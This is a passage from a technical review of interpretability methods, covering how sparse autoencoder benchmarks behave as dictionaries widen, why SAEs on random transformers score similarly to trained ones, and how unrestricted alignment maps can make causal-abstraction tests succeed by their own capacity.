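This score is the share of the SAE's "starts with A" signal that comes from latents other than the main ones. All other correctly classified words score 0, and the final figure is the average.

### SAEBench's dictionaries at three widths

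Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used seven architectures and L0 targets from 20 to 640, and trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

They also tested whether an SAE keeps different concepts in different latents. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), they trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it learned to use gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most relevant to gender to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves. For example, if accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.81, and a classifier trained directly on profession would reach 0.95, the score is 0.21 divided by 0.35, or 0.60.

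Matryoshka SAEs behaved differently from the other architectures. They contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct activations using only its own latents. The training objective therefore rewards preserving general latents as the dictionary grows.

| Score | ReLU | Matryoshka | Five other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better | Better |
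| Autointerp | Better | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse | Worse |
| SCR | Better | Better | Mostly worse |

*General direction of change on Gemma-2-2B as dictionaries widen. The ReLU entry for SCR comes from the step from 16,000 to 65,000 latents.*

In every case, the scores researchers most often use to compare SAEs improved and absorption got worse. The ReLU result for SCR is less encouraging than it looks because ReLU SAEs started with the lowest SCR scores. It is also hard to reconcile with Karvonen and colleagues' statement that Matryoshka was the only architecture to improve at separating concepts. Sparse probing scores differed little between widths and stayed within a narrow range.

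The comparison averages over SAEs with L0 between 40 and 200, and the size of the changes varied with L0. Sparsity also affects many of the same scores. A higher L0 generally improved reconstruction and reduced absorption, while a lower L0 often improved interpretability. If two dictionaries differ in both width and L0, a difference in their scores may therefore not be due to width.

Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google, at widths from 16,000 to one million. The loss-recovered and autointerp scores improved consistently with width. The absorption and SCR scores got worse, as did targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which measures whether removing one concept's latents leaves probes for other concepts intact.

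Some of the decline on SCR could come from the test itself, which zeroes a fixed number of latents, usually 20. If a wider dictionary spreads gender over four times as many latents, zeroing 20 will remove less of it. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents zeroed and still found a decline in most architectures, but they always zeroed the same number at both widths. A fairer test of this explanation would compare zeroing 20 latents in the narrow dictionary with zeroing 80 in one four times as wide.

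Training length is another possible cause. Every SAE was trained on the same amount of text, so a wide dictionary had fewer examples to learn each latent from. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training. The results also depend on the subject model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics weakly. Chanin has since questioned how reliable the benchmark's metrics are, so changes in a consistent direction are stronger evidence than any single change.

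### Blue squares and Einstein

Absorption merges a general concept into a specific one. Leask and colleagues found that wide dictionaries also merge concepts that have no such relation. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has learned no new concept and no longer has a latent for "blue".

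A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on the network's activations. One with 2,304 latents used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2. It broke down the dictionary's latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

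GPT-4o-mini then received only the descriptions of these parts and picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on the network. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with the nearest of these latents and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of latents found in a narrow one.

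The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's directions, so much of the dictionary does not reduce to combinations in this way. Some of the 55% may come from the meta-SAE's own capacity. Training a meta-SAE on random directions, which have no shared structure, would show how much variance it can explain through capacity alone.

### Do latents fire when they should?

Both absorbed and combined latents can have clean activating examples and still miss text they should fire on. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this directly using feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires on new text resembling its activating examples.

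For each latent, they collected 15 activating snippets from 2 million tokens of text. They took the ten strongest and sampled the other five with a preference for higher activations. Each snippet contained the activating token and the ten tokens on either side of it. GPT-4.1-mini read the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the latent.

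The method doesn't use a written description. If researchers generate text from a description and the latent doesn't activate, they can't tell whether the latent is unreliable or the description is wrong. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues first examined a Gemma Scope SAE with one million latents. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with autointerp scores (0.24). Most of the 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9 were reliable, but 82 fired on half or fewer of the newly generated texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Eight never fired, though for three of them the problem may be the texts, which began with the words meant to activate the latent.

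To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a latent's activating examples. The raters did not know where each text came from. All the latents had autointerp scores of at least 0.9.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, but the latent stayed silent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
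| Real activating text | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

People could hardly tell the 62 failed texts from real ones, and called only one unrelated. The generated texts weren't simply copies either, since they shared a run of five or more tokens with an activating example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for pairs of activating examples.

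They then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 20 and 200. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with one million. At a given width, SAEs with higher L0 were more sensitive, as one would expect if sparsity makes general latents activate less often.

Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies, and scores still declined with dictionary width. Differences in firing rates alone therefore don't explain the decline.

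Selection is harder to rule out, because the filtering removed more latents from wider dictionaries. Latents were dropped if they had fewer than 15 activating examples, or if they failed to fire on more than a tenth of those examples after truncation.

| Dictionary width | Latents examined | Latents kept | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59% |
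| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 79% |

The averages at one million latents thus describe about a fifth of those examined, probably the simpler ones that need little context. If this selection favours reliable latents, it raises the scores of the widest dictionaries most, and the true decline is larger than reported. Changing the cutoff for the shortened examples did not remove the trend. But the results do not cover rare latents, which are the main reason for training a very wide dictionary.

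Width could also lower the measured score by making some patterns harder to imitate. A narrow latent may depend on a subtle detail that both GPT-4.1-mini and a human reader overlook. If such latents are more common in wide dictionaries, some of their apparent misses are failures to imitate the right pattern. The human check does not test this, because it did not compare dictionaries of different widths.

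Tian and colleagues report the same decline across the seven SAEBench architectures, including Matryoshka, but the evidence there is less clear than on Gemma Scope, where the dictionaries are much larger. In their table for Gemma-2-2B, the averages after filtering hardly change: 0.984 with 4,000 latents, 0.982 with 16,000, and between 0.978 and 0.986 with 65,000. Before filtering, they fall from 0.918 to 0.875, and then to between 0.776 and 0.893 depending on the architecture.

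### How many latents should there be?

These results raise the question of what a dictionary ought to contain. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the purpose of an SAE. If people are to explain a model's behaviour in terms of latents, they argue, the latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", ideally with one latent for each concept. From this they derive five requirements:

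- Different latents stand for different concepts (non-redundancy).
- Every concept has a latent (completeness).
- Each latent stands for one concept (monosemanticity).
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents fire on any one input.

Under this framework, an SAE can be too narrow or too wide. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts must leave out some concepts or use some latents for several concepts each, while one with more latents than concepts must leave some latents unused or give several to the same concept. Nobody knows the right number of latents for a real language model, and it depends on how finely one chooses to divide concepts.

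Zhang and Wang tested how the requirements relate on 246 SAEBench SAEs. They used loss recovered as a stand-in for completeness and the autointerp score for monosemanticity. The two had a rank correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among dictionaries with about 4,000 latents. They conclude that a small SAE has to trade faithful reconstruction for interpretable latents.

That may be so, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it. The SAEs of each width also differ in L0, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that raising L0 tends to improve reconstruction and harm interpretability. This would produce a negative correlation even if width played no part. Comparing SAEs with the same width and L0 would help separate the two explanations.

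Reconstruction also seems to drive some scores meant to measure how well an SAE separates concepts. RAVEL, for example, tests whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about the language spoken there. Across SAEs, the rank correlation with loss recovered was 0.97 for RAVEL and 0.77 for TPP. An SAE has to capture a concept before it can keep that concept separate from others, so better reconstruction can raise these scores without any improvement in separation. L0 may again account for part of the relationship.

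Most benchmarks weight every latent equally when averaging scores, although a few latents supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Widening a dictionary can add thousands of rare latents that raise the average score without any change in the most frequently firing ones.

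They therefore scored latents separately according to their share of the activation. A language model read a description of at most 15 words and ranked three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing gets the full order right one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of activation and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, and the main grader was a seven-billion-parameter model, which is weak by current standards. The gap persisted, though, in a check on six SAEs that also used GPT-5.6 Sol.

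The latents with the largest shares were also more likely to duplicate each other. In one dictionary of 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but their decoder directions were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). The two rarely fired together, yet adding either direction to the activations had much the same effect on the model's output. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. An SAE with many such pairs has fewer distinct directions than its width suggests, and neither reconstruction nor L0 would detect this.

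### The case for rare features

The best argument for wide dictionaries is that networks represent many rare concepts that a small dictionary has no room for. Leask and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. They also tested the idea by moving latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching.

A latent from the larger SAE probably supplies missing information if adding it to the smaller SAE improves reconstruction. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice. The similarity of decoder directions predicted this effect fairly well, so it was used to sort latents quickly. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary were new relative to a 768-latent dictionary.

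One of the new latents fired on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The other new latents showed a similar pattern on average. This is better evidence than a lower overall error because it links the smaller SAE's failures to the text where the new latents fire. Splitting, absorption and combination therefore cannot account for everything a wider dictionary adds.

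This evidence is still weaker than it might seem. Adding all the new latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, but it also increased L0, which lowers error by itself. The phrase "make sure" is also common. The comparison shows that 768 latents are too few for GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the last half million latents in a dictionary of one million correspond to anything in Gemma.

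If rare latents reflect real features, SAEs trained separately on the same activations should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 SAE of the same size. But Zhang and Wang cite a 2025 result from Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. Agreement evidently varies widely between set-ups, so researchers would need to measure it for the rare latents specifically.

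Even good agreement between two SAEs would not be conclusive, because regularities in the text can lead both to learn the same latent. For example, both may learn a latent for a rare word whether or not the network uses that word. The lower reconstruction error is not conclusive either, since extra latents can also reduce the error for a network that has never been trained.

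## Trained and random transformers receive similar scores, 2025

An SAE can find regularities in any activations that contain them, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how well SAEs score on such networks. They randomised the weights of Pythia models of five sizes in several ways, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and graded the latents with a standard autointerp pipeline. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

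### Five versions of each model

The models had 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. All SAEs in the main experiments were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and an expansion factor of 64, meaning 64 latents for each coordinate of the activation vector. Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open text dataset. The SAEs covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion model and every fourth layer of the largest.

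The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. The researchers report the scores as AUROC, where chance is 0.5.

They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights inside the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
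| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Initial weights | Random, as they were before the first training step | Random, as they were before the first training step |
| Noise control | Learned | Fresh Gaussian noise each time a token occurs |

The version that keeps the trained embeddings shows what an SAE can find when only the embeddings reflect training. Related words may still have similar vectors in this version. Full re-randomisation removes that information too, but keeps the typical size of the trained weights. The initial-weights version has the weight sizes from before training, so comparing it with full re-randomisation shows how much the scale of the weights matters.

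In all three random versions, a token still has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The noise control removes this consistency but keeps the trained layers. It gives a floor for the pipeline's scores but doesn't show how noise would affect an untrained network.

### Scores by size and layer

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap in small models is consistent with Anthropic's earlier comparison on a one-layer transformer. Scores fell with depth in the 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter models, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model.

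Heap and colleagues plot most of these results as curves, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model they list exact scores for two randomly sampled latents at each layer they analysed. Averaging these scores over each half of the network gives a rough idea of the numbers.

| Version | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
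| Fully re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Initial weights | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

*Each figure is the average of eight latents.*

Over all 16 latents, the trained network averages 0.85 and the random ones average 0.84 to 0.87. The trained network scores higher than the random ones in the early layers and lower in the later ones, where one would expect its most sophisticated features. Eight latents are too few to establish a reversal, but if it holds in larger samples, a researcher who picked the layer with the best score would tend to avoid the later layers.

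Explained variance followed a similar pattern. It was close in trained and random networks and often far lower in the noise control. Reconstruction error tended to fall with depth in the trained and random networks and to rise in the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is the hardest input to reconstruct because, for a given mean and variance, it has the least structure.

The re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the initial-weights version did. The difference was clearest in the sum of the latent activations in larger models. The scale of the weights is a likely cause, since re-randomising preserves it. Researchers who use only the network's initial weights as a control could therefore mistake a difference in scale for something the network had learned.

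Loss recovered can't be meaningfully compared between trained and random networks. Its denominator is the loss with zeros minus the loss with the original activations, which is close to zero in a random network. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 10.8. Suppose a random network has a loss of 10.80 with zeros, 10.78 with its own activations and 10.79 with the SAE's reconstructions. Its loss recovered is 0.01 divided by 0.02, or 0.5, but the difference of 0.02 is meaningless. If the original activations gave a slightly higher loss than zeros, the denominator would be negative. Heap and colleagues therefore interpret this score only for the trained networks, where it resembled values from other studies.

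The researchers checked whether too little training explained the results by repeating part of the experiment with a billion tokens on the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models. The results were qualitatively similar. They also repeated the 70-million-parameter experiment with five random seeds to measure the uncertainty in its results. They did not do this for the larger models, where the trained and random scores were closest.

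### Larger models came with wider dictionaries

Fuzzing scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Networks with random weights showed the rise too, so at least part of it does not come from what larger models learn. The fixed expansion factor is a likely cause, since it made several other quantities grow with model size.

| Model | Coordinates in the activation vector | Latents in the SAE | Share of latents active on a token |
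|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 32,768 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 160 million | 768 | 49,152 | 1 in 1,536 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 65,536 | 1 in 2,048 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 131,072 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 262,144 | 1 in 8,192 |

The largest model's dictionary was eight times as wide as the smallest one's, and Heap and colleagues suspect that this raised the scores. Comparing the widths with the vocabulary size suggests how this could happen in a random network. At 70 million parameters, the dictionary has fewer latents than the vocabulary has tokens, so an SAE that represents every token must use some latents for several unrelated ones. At 6.9 billion, there are about five latents per token. An SAE that mostly encodes the identity of the current token would therefore produce cleaner latents on the larger model, which would also help explain why random networks caught up with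 trained ones.

The activation vector also became longer, which is another possible explanation besides dictionary width. Random vectors overlap less in a space with more dimensions, and the typical cosine similarity between two of them with $n$ coordinates is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.044 for 512 coordinates and 0.016 for 4,096. Random embeddings therefore interfere with one another less in a larger model, and an SAE could separate them more easily even if its width stayed the same. The main experiment cannot distinguish the effect of model size from that of dictionary width.

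Two smaller experiments varied the dictionary and kept the model fixed. On the 160-million-parameter model, Heap and colleagues used expansion factors from 16 to 128, which gives 12,288 to 98,304 latents, another eightfold range. The standard metrics stayed broadly stable, and the versions of the model kept their order. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they trained SAEs with an expansion factor of only 2 and four active latents. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than with the default settings, but autointerp scores stayed similar.

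These results are evidence against explanations based on width alone, including the one Heap and colleagues propose. They don't rule out a modest contribution from width. Paulo and colleagues found a gain of 0.03 from an eightfold increase in width, which would be easy to miss with 100 latents per SAE. The experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model also reduced the width by a factor of 32 and the number of active latents from 32 to 4 at the same time. The second change partly offset the first, so the share of latents active on each token rose only fourfold.

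Trained models provide some evidence on the same question. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted latents that respond to a single whole word and its variants. With 16,384 latents per layer in both models, the count was equivalent to 0.47% of one layer's dictionary in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. They also found that wider dictionaries contain a larger share of such latents. If such latents help raise autointerp scores, the average should fall with a larger subject model and rise with a wider dictionary. That favours width over model size as a cause of the rise, but the study compared only two models, and its strict definition excludes most of the simple latents found in random networks.

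The rise also contrasts with OpenAI's 2023 result for neurons, where simulation scores fell as the subject model grew. The two trends are compatible because simulation and fuzzing are different tasks, and neurons and SAE latents are different units. A network's architecture fixes its neurons, while an SAE gives each larger model a new and wider dictionary, in which each latent fires more rarely. The rise in fuzzing scores doesn't show that larger models are easier to understand, since it also appears in untrained networks.

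### Why a random network has sparse structure

An SAE can reconstruct activations well only if they are close to sums of a few directions. Heap and colleagues consider two ways a random network's activations could have this form. Text may already have sparse structure that the random layers preserve, or the layers may amplify such structure or even create it.

Preservation is easiest to see for a single linear layer. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, written $x = Ds$. The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $s$ is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. A layer with a random matrix $A$ computes

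$$Ax = A(Ds) = (AD)s$$

The output is again a sum of a few directions, which are now columns of $AD$. The coefficients $s$ haven't changed, so the same few are active. An SAE trained on the output can find the new directions and recover the old coefficients, unless $A$ makes some of the directions too similar to separate.

Token embeddings are an extreme case, because looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying a matrix by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The residual stream carries the embedding forward, so a latent for one token can survive many random layers. The equation no longer holds exactly, however, once the model applies attention and nonlinear steps such as ReLU.

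To examine the nonlinear case, Heap and colleagues built artificial data from 512 known features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They first tested whether SAEs could recover these features by finding the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature, then averaging those similarities. Recovery was nearly perfect with enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty.

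They then separately passed the data and Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance through a random MLP with one hidden layer, and trained SAEs on the MLP's inputs and outputs in each case. The MLP's output has no known features to recover, so they measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given level of explained variance.

The artificial data allowed much sparser reconstructions than the noise before the MLP, but only slightly sparser ones after it. Heap and colleagues infer that random MLPs produce fairly sparse outputs regardless of the input, which supports the idea that random layers can create sparse structure. They repeated the test on GloVe vectors, which are word vectors learned from raw text. The word vectors had a smaller advantage over matched noise than the artificial data did, and a random MLP made both the word vectors and the noise easier to reconstruct sparsely.

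Sparse structure that the layers create doesn't explain why the latents are easy to describe. To get a high autointerp score, a latent's activity has to track something in the text. If random layers turn noise into sparse activations, the latents will track the noise. The noise control's scores stayed at chance even though its activations had passed through trained layers, which is consistent with this explanation. Its reconstruction errors also tended to rise with depth. They should fall if each layer adds sparse structure, but activations that grow in size from layer to layer could also explain the rise.

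Preservation therefore seems the better explanation for the autointerp scores, while both processes could contribute to the reconstruction scores. Heap and colleagues do not settle the question. Their toy network had no attention and no residual stream, and the tests on word vectors used a single random seed.

Preservation could also explain why random networks did so much worse in the earlier study of chess and Othello. In text, a rare word such as "serendipitous" often stands for a specific concept, so sparse structure in the input already corresponds to meaning. In chess, by contrast, a useful concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once isn't necessarily rare.

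### Most of the random networks' latents were about tokens

When the preprint appeared, critics objected that single-token latents, the easiest kind to explain, could account for the random networks' high scores. The published examples support this objection. Each of the nine latents that Heap and colleagues show from random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on a single token in its top examples, such as "trainers", "papers", "small", "tasks" or "Stark".

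To measure this, they calculated each latent's token entropy. They took the examples used to write the description, added up the latent's activation on each distinct token $t$, and divided by the total to get a share $p_t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

It is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. The averages for the 16 latents listed for each version show the pattern.

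| Version | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Initial weights | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the trained network, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens than those in early layers, while latents in the random networks respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The early layers of trained and random networks look alike on this measure, so a study that examined only those layers might find no difference.

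Entropy alone does not distinguish the later layers of the trained network from the noise control, whose latents fire on many tokens for no describable reason. The autointerp score is also needed. Entropy and autointerp score were negatively correlated in the random networks, where latents that responded to more tokens tended to have descriptions that scored lower. The correlation was weaker in the trained network because some latents responded to many tokens and still had good descriptions.

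One latent in layer 20 of the trained network, for example, fired on pieces of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", with an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90. Another, in layer 16, fired on numbers in addresses, with an entropy of 0.41 and a fuzzing score of 0.96. Among the listed latents, 4 of the 16 from the trained network have an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.8. None of the 48 from random networks or the 16 from the noise control do. These cut-offs were chosen after looking at the data, so the count is only an illustration, but it separates the trained network from the others far better than average scores do.

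The objection about single tokens is therefore largely right, but it doesn't justify relying on the average score. It explains how a random network can score as high on average as a trained one, and the trained network's average also includes simple latents. Unless researchers report how many latents are simple, readers can't tell what a high average reflects.

The number of single-token latents depends heavily on the definition. Cho and colleagues counted a latent only if its strongest activation exceeded the next by at least 30% of the strongest value, one word made up at least 60% of its top 20 activating tokens, and that word was complete. In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents across all 12 layers qualified, 91% of them in the first layer. Dropping the requirement for complete words raised the count to 4,227. Many latents in Heap and colleagues' random networks fire on fragments such as "lat" and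 "Pul", which the stricter count would exclude.

The same study supports the claim that such latents are easy to describe. The stored description contained the exact token for 64% of the strictly defined latents, compared with 8% of the others.

The single-token account fits some latents in the random networks less well. One description listed the words "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and scored 0.92. Such a list may predict the latent well, but it doesn't identify a concept. In other cases, the description doesn't match the examples shown. The description "Polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.95 for a latent that fired on "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Single tokens can't explain that score, which raises doubts about fuzzing itself that researchers examined in 2026.

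Heap and colleagues acknowledge that token entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. A latent that fires on "span" only in web-page code has zero entropy, even though it depends on context, while a latent that fires on an arbitrary collection of tokens has high entropy. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained from another seed (stable) with those that don't (unstable). The stable latents ranged from single words to broad concepts, and the unstable ones included punctuation and fragments of words. Both groups contained low-entropy and high-entropy latents, so low entropy is a poor reason to discard a latent.

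A single-token latent can still matter to the network. Cho and colleagues set such latents to zero in trained models and measured the change in the model's raw next-token score for the corresponding token. The score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE. They identified these latents by the similarity between decoder directions and token embeddings, so they weren't exactly the same latents as in the strict count. Removing a latent can give evidence that a trained network uses it, which neither a description score nor token entropy can provide.

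### A narrower claim

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a January 2025 preprint, concluded that latents from random and trained networks were "approximately equally interpretable" as measured by autointerp. Readers could easily take this to mean that SAEs reveal nothing about what a network has learned.

Heap and colleagues changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The abstract limits the similarity to "many settings" and describes the usual metrics as useful but insufficient. The claim is now about what the scores can detect. The entropy results fit this claim much better than they fit the old title, because they show that the latents of trained and random networks differ.

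The later version also raises the possibility that an SAE might be interpreting a random network correctly. Such a network does perform a simple computation by passing on, and perhaps amplifying, the sparse structure of its input. A high score for a latent that fires on "vegetables" can then be correct without being evidence that the network learned anything.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the baseline into a statistical test. Researchers choose a score, apply the same interpretability method to many randomised copies of the network, and count how often a copy scores at least as high as the original. If few copies do, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original's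 score.

Testing a trained model against random copies would take a lot of compute for SAEs. Each version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model took Heap and colleagues about 70 hours on one A100 GPU. A test at the usual 5% level needs at least 19 random copies, or about 1,330 hours for a single model. More copies would not help if the score were an average that simple latents can raise as easily in a random network as in a trained one. A better score would be the share of latents that respond to many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions.

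## Decoders that succeed through their own capacity, 2025

Probe accuracy and autointerp scores don't show whether a network uses what researchers find in it. Causal abstraction is meant to test this. Researchers change the network's activations and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Activation verbalisation could also offer more than a probe, since a language model answers open questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. But both methods place a powerful component between the activations and the result, and this component can produce a good score by itself.

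### Swapping activations between two inputs

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One proposed algorithm first checks whether the left pair matches, stores the result in a variable $L$, and then compares $L$ with the result for the right pair. An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, tests this proposal with two inputs, called the base and the source.

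| | Left pair | Right pair | $L$ | Right pair matches? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A | B, C | yes | no | no |
| Source | D, E | F, F | no | yes | no |
| Base, with $L$ from the source | A, A | B, C | no | no | yes |

Researchers run the network on the base, but at one layer they replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds $L$ with the source's version. If the network stores $L$ there, it should now answer "yes", even though it answers "no" to each input on its own. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Random guessing would give an IIA of about 0.5 on this task.

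A variable rarely sits in a few neurons of its own, so researchers first transform the activation $h$ with an alignment map $\varphi$. The map must be invertible. Some coordinates of $\varphi(h)$ stand for $L$, and the swap takes place there:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{source}})_{L},\; \varphi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Distributed alignment search, the usual way to find $\varphi$, keeps the network frozen and trains the map by gradient descent until the outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. This training rewards the map for correct outputs regardless of how it produces them.

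In most studies the map is an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, and is therefore linear. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a rotation and takes high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method with any learnable, invertible function.

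### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
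- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map gives perfect IIA. The one constructed in the proof works like a lookup table. Only countably many activations occur when the network runs on actual inputs, out of an uncountable space of possible activations. The map can therefore give any two activations that occur different values in every coordinate, so any one coordinate is enough to identify the input.

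After a swap, the coordinate for $L$ identifies the source and the remaining coordinates identify the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would answer. The swapped vector usually matches no activation that the network produces naturally, so $\varphi^{-1}$ can send it anywhere. By the third condition, some activation makes the later layers give the required answer. Because those layers are continuous, every activation in some region around it gives the same answer. The region always contains an unused point, and $\varphi^{-1}$ sends the swapped vector there.

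In the example above, the map would recognise "D, E, F, F" in one coordinate and "A, A, B, C" in the others, and choose an activation that produces "yes". The network has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give either answer, but it does not have to compare D with E.

The conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights keeps its inputs distinct with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third condition can fail in models with very large vocabularies, but this seems rare. The theorem's main limitation is that it only shows that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call the map a form of extreme overfitting, since constructing it requires perfect information about the network and its activations, and nothing guarantees that training on a finite dataset would find it.

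### Maps that training did find

To see what training can find, they compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the activation unchanged, and they searched for the best neurons to swap. The second is an orthogonal matrix. The third is a reversible residual network (RevNet), which is nonlinear and invertible by design. Its capacity grows with its width and number of layers.

The first subject model was a small MLP with three hidden layers of 16 units, which solved the matching-pairs task with over 99% accuracy. Its inputs were random vectors of four numbers instead of letters. With a linear map, IIA was high in the early layers and dropped substantially in the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the variable. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so the scores no longer indicated a location.

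On the same task, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on an MLP with random weights. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task. But almost every test creates an activation that the network would not produce by itself, so the map can still determine the answer. As the MLP trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

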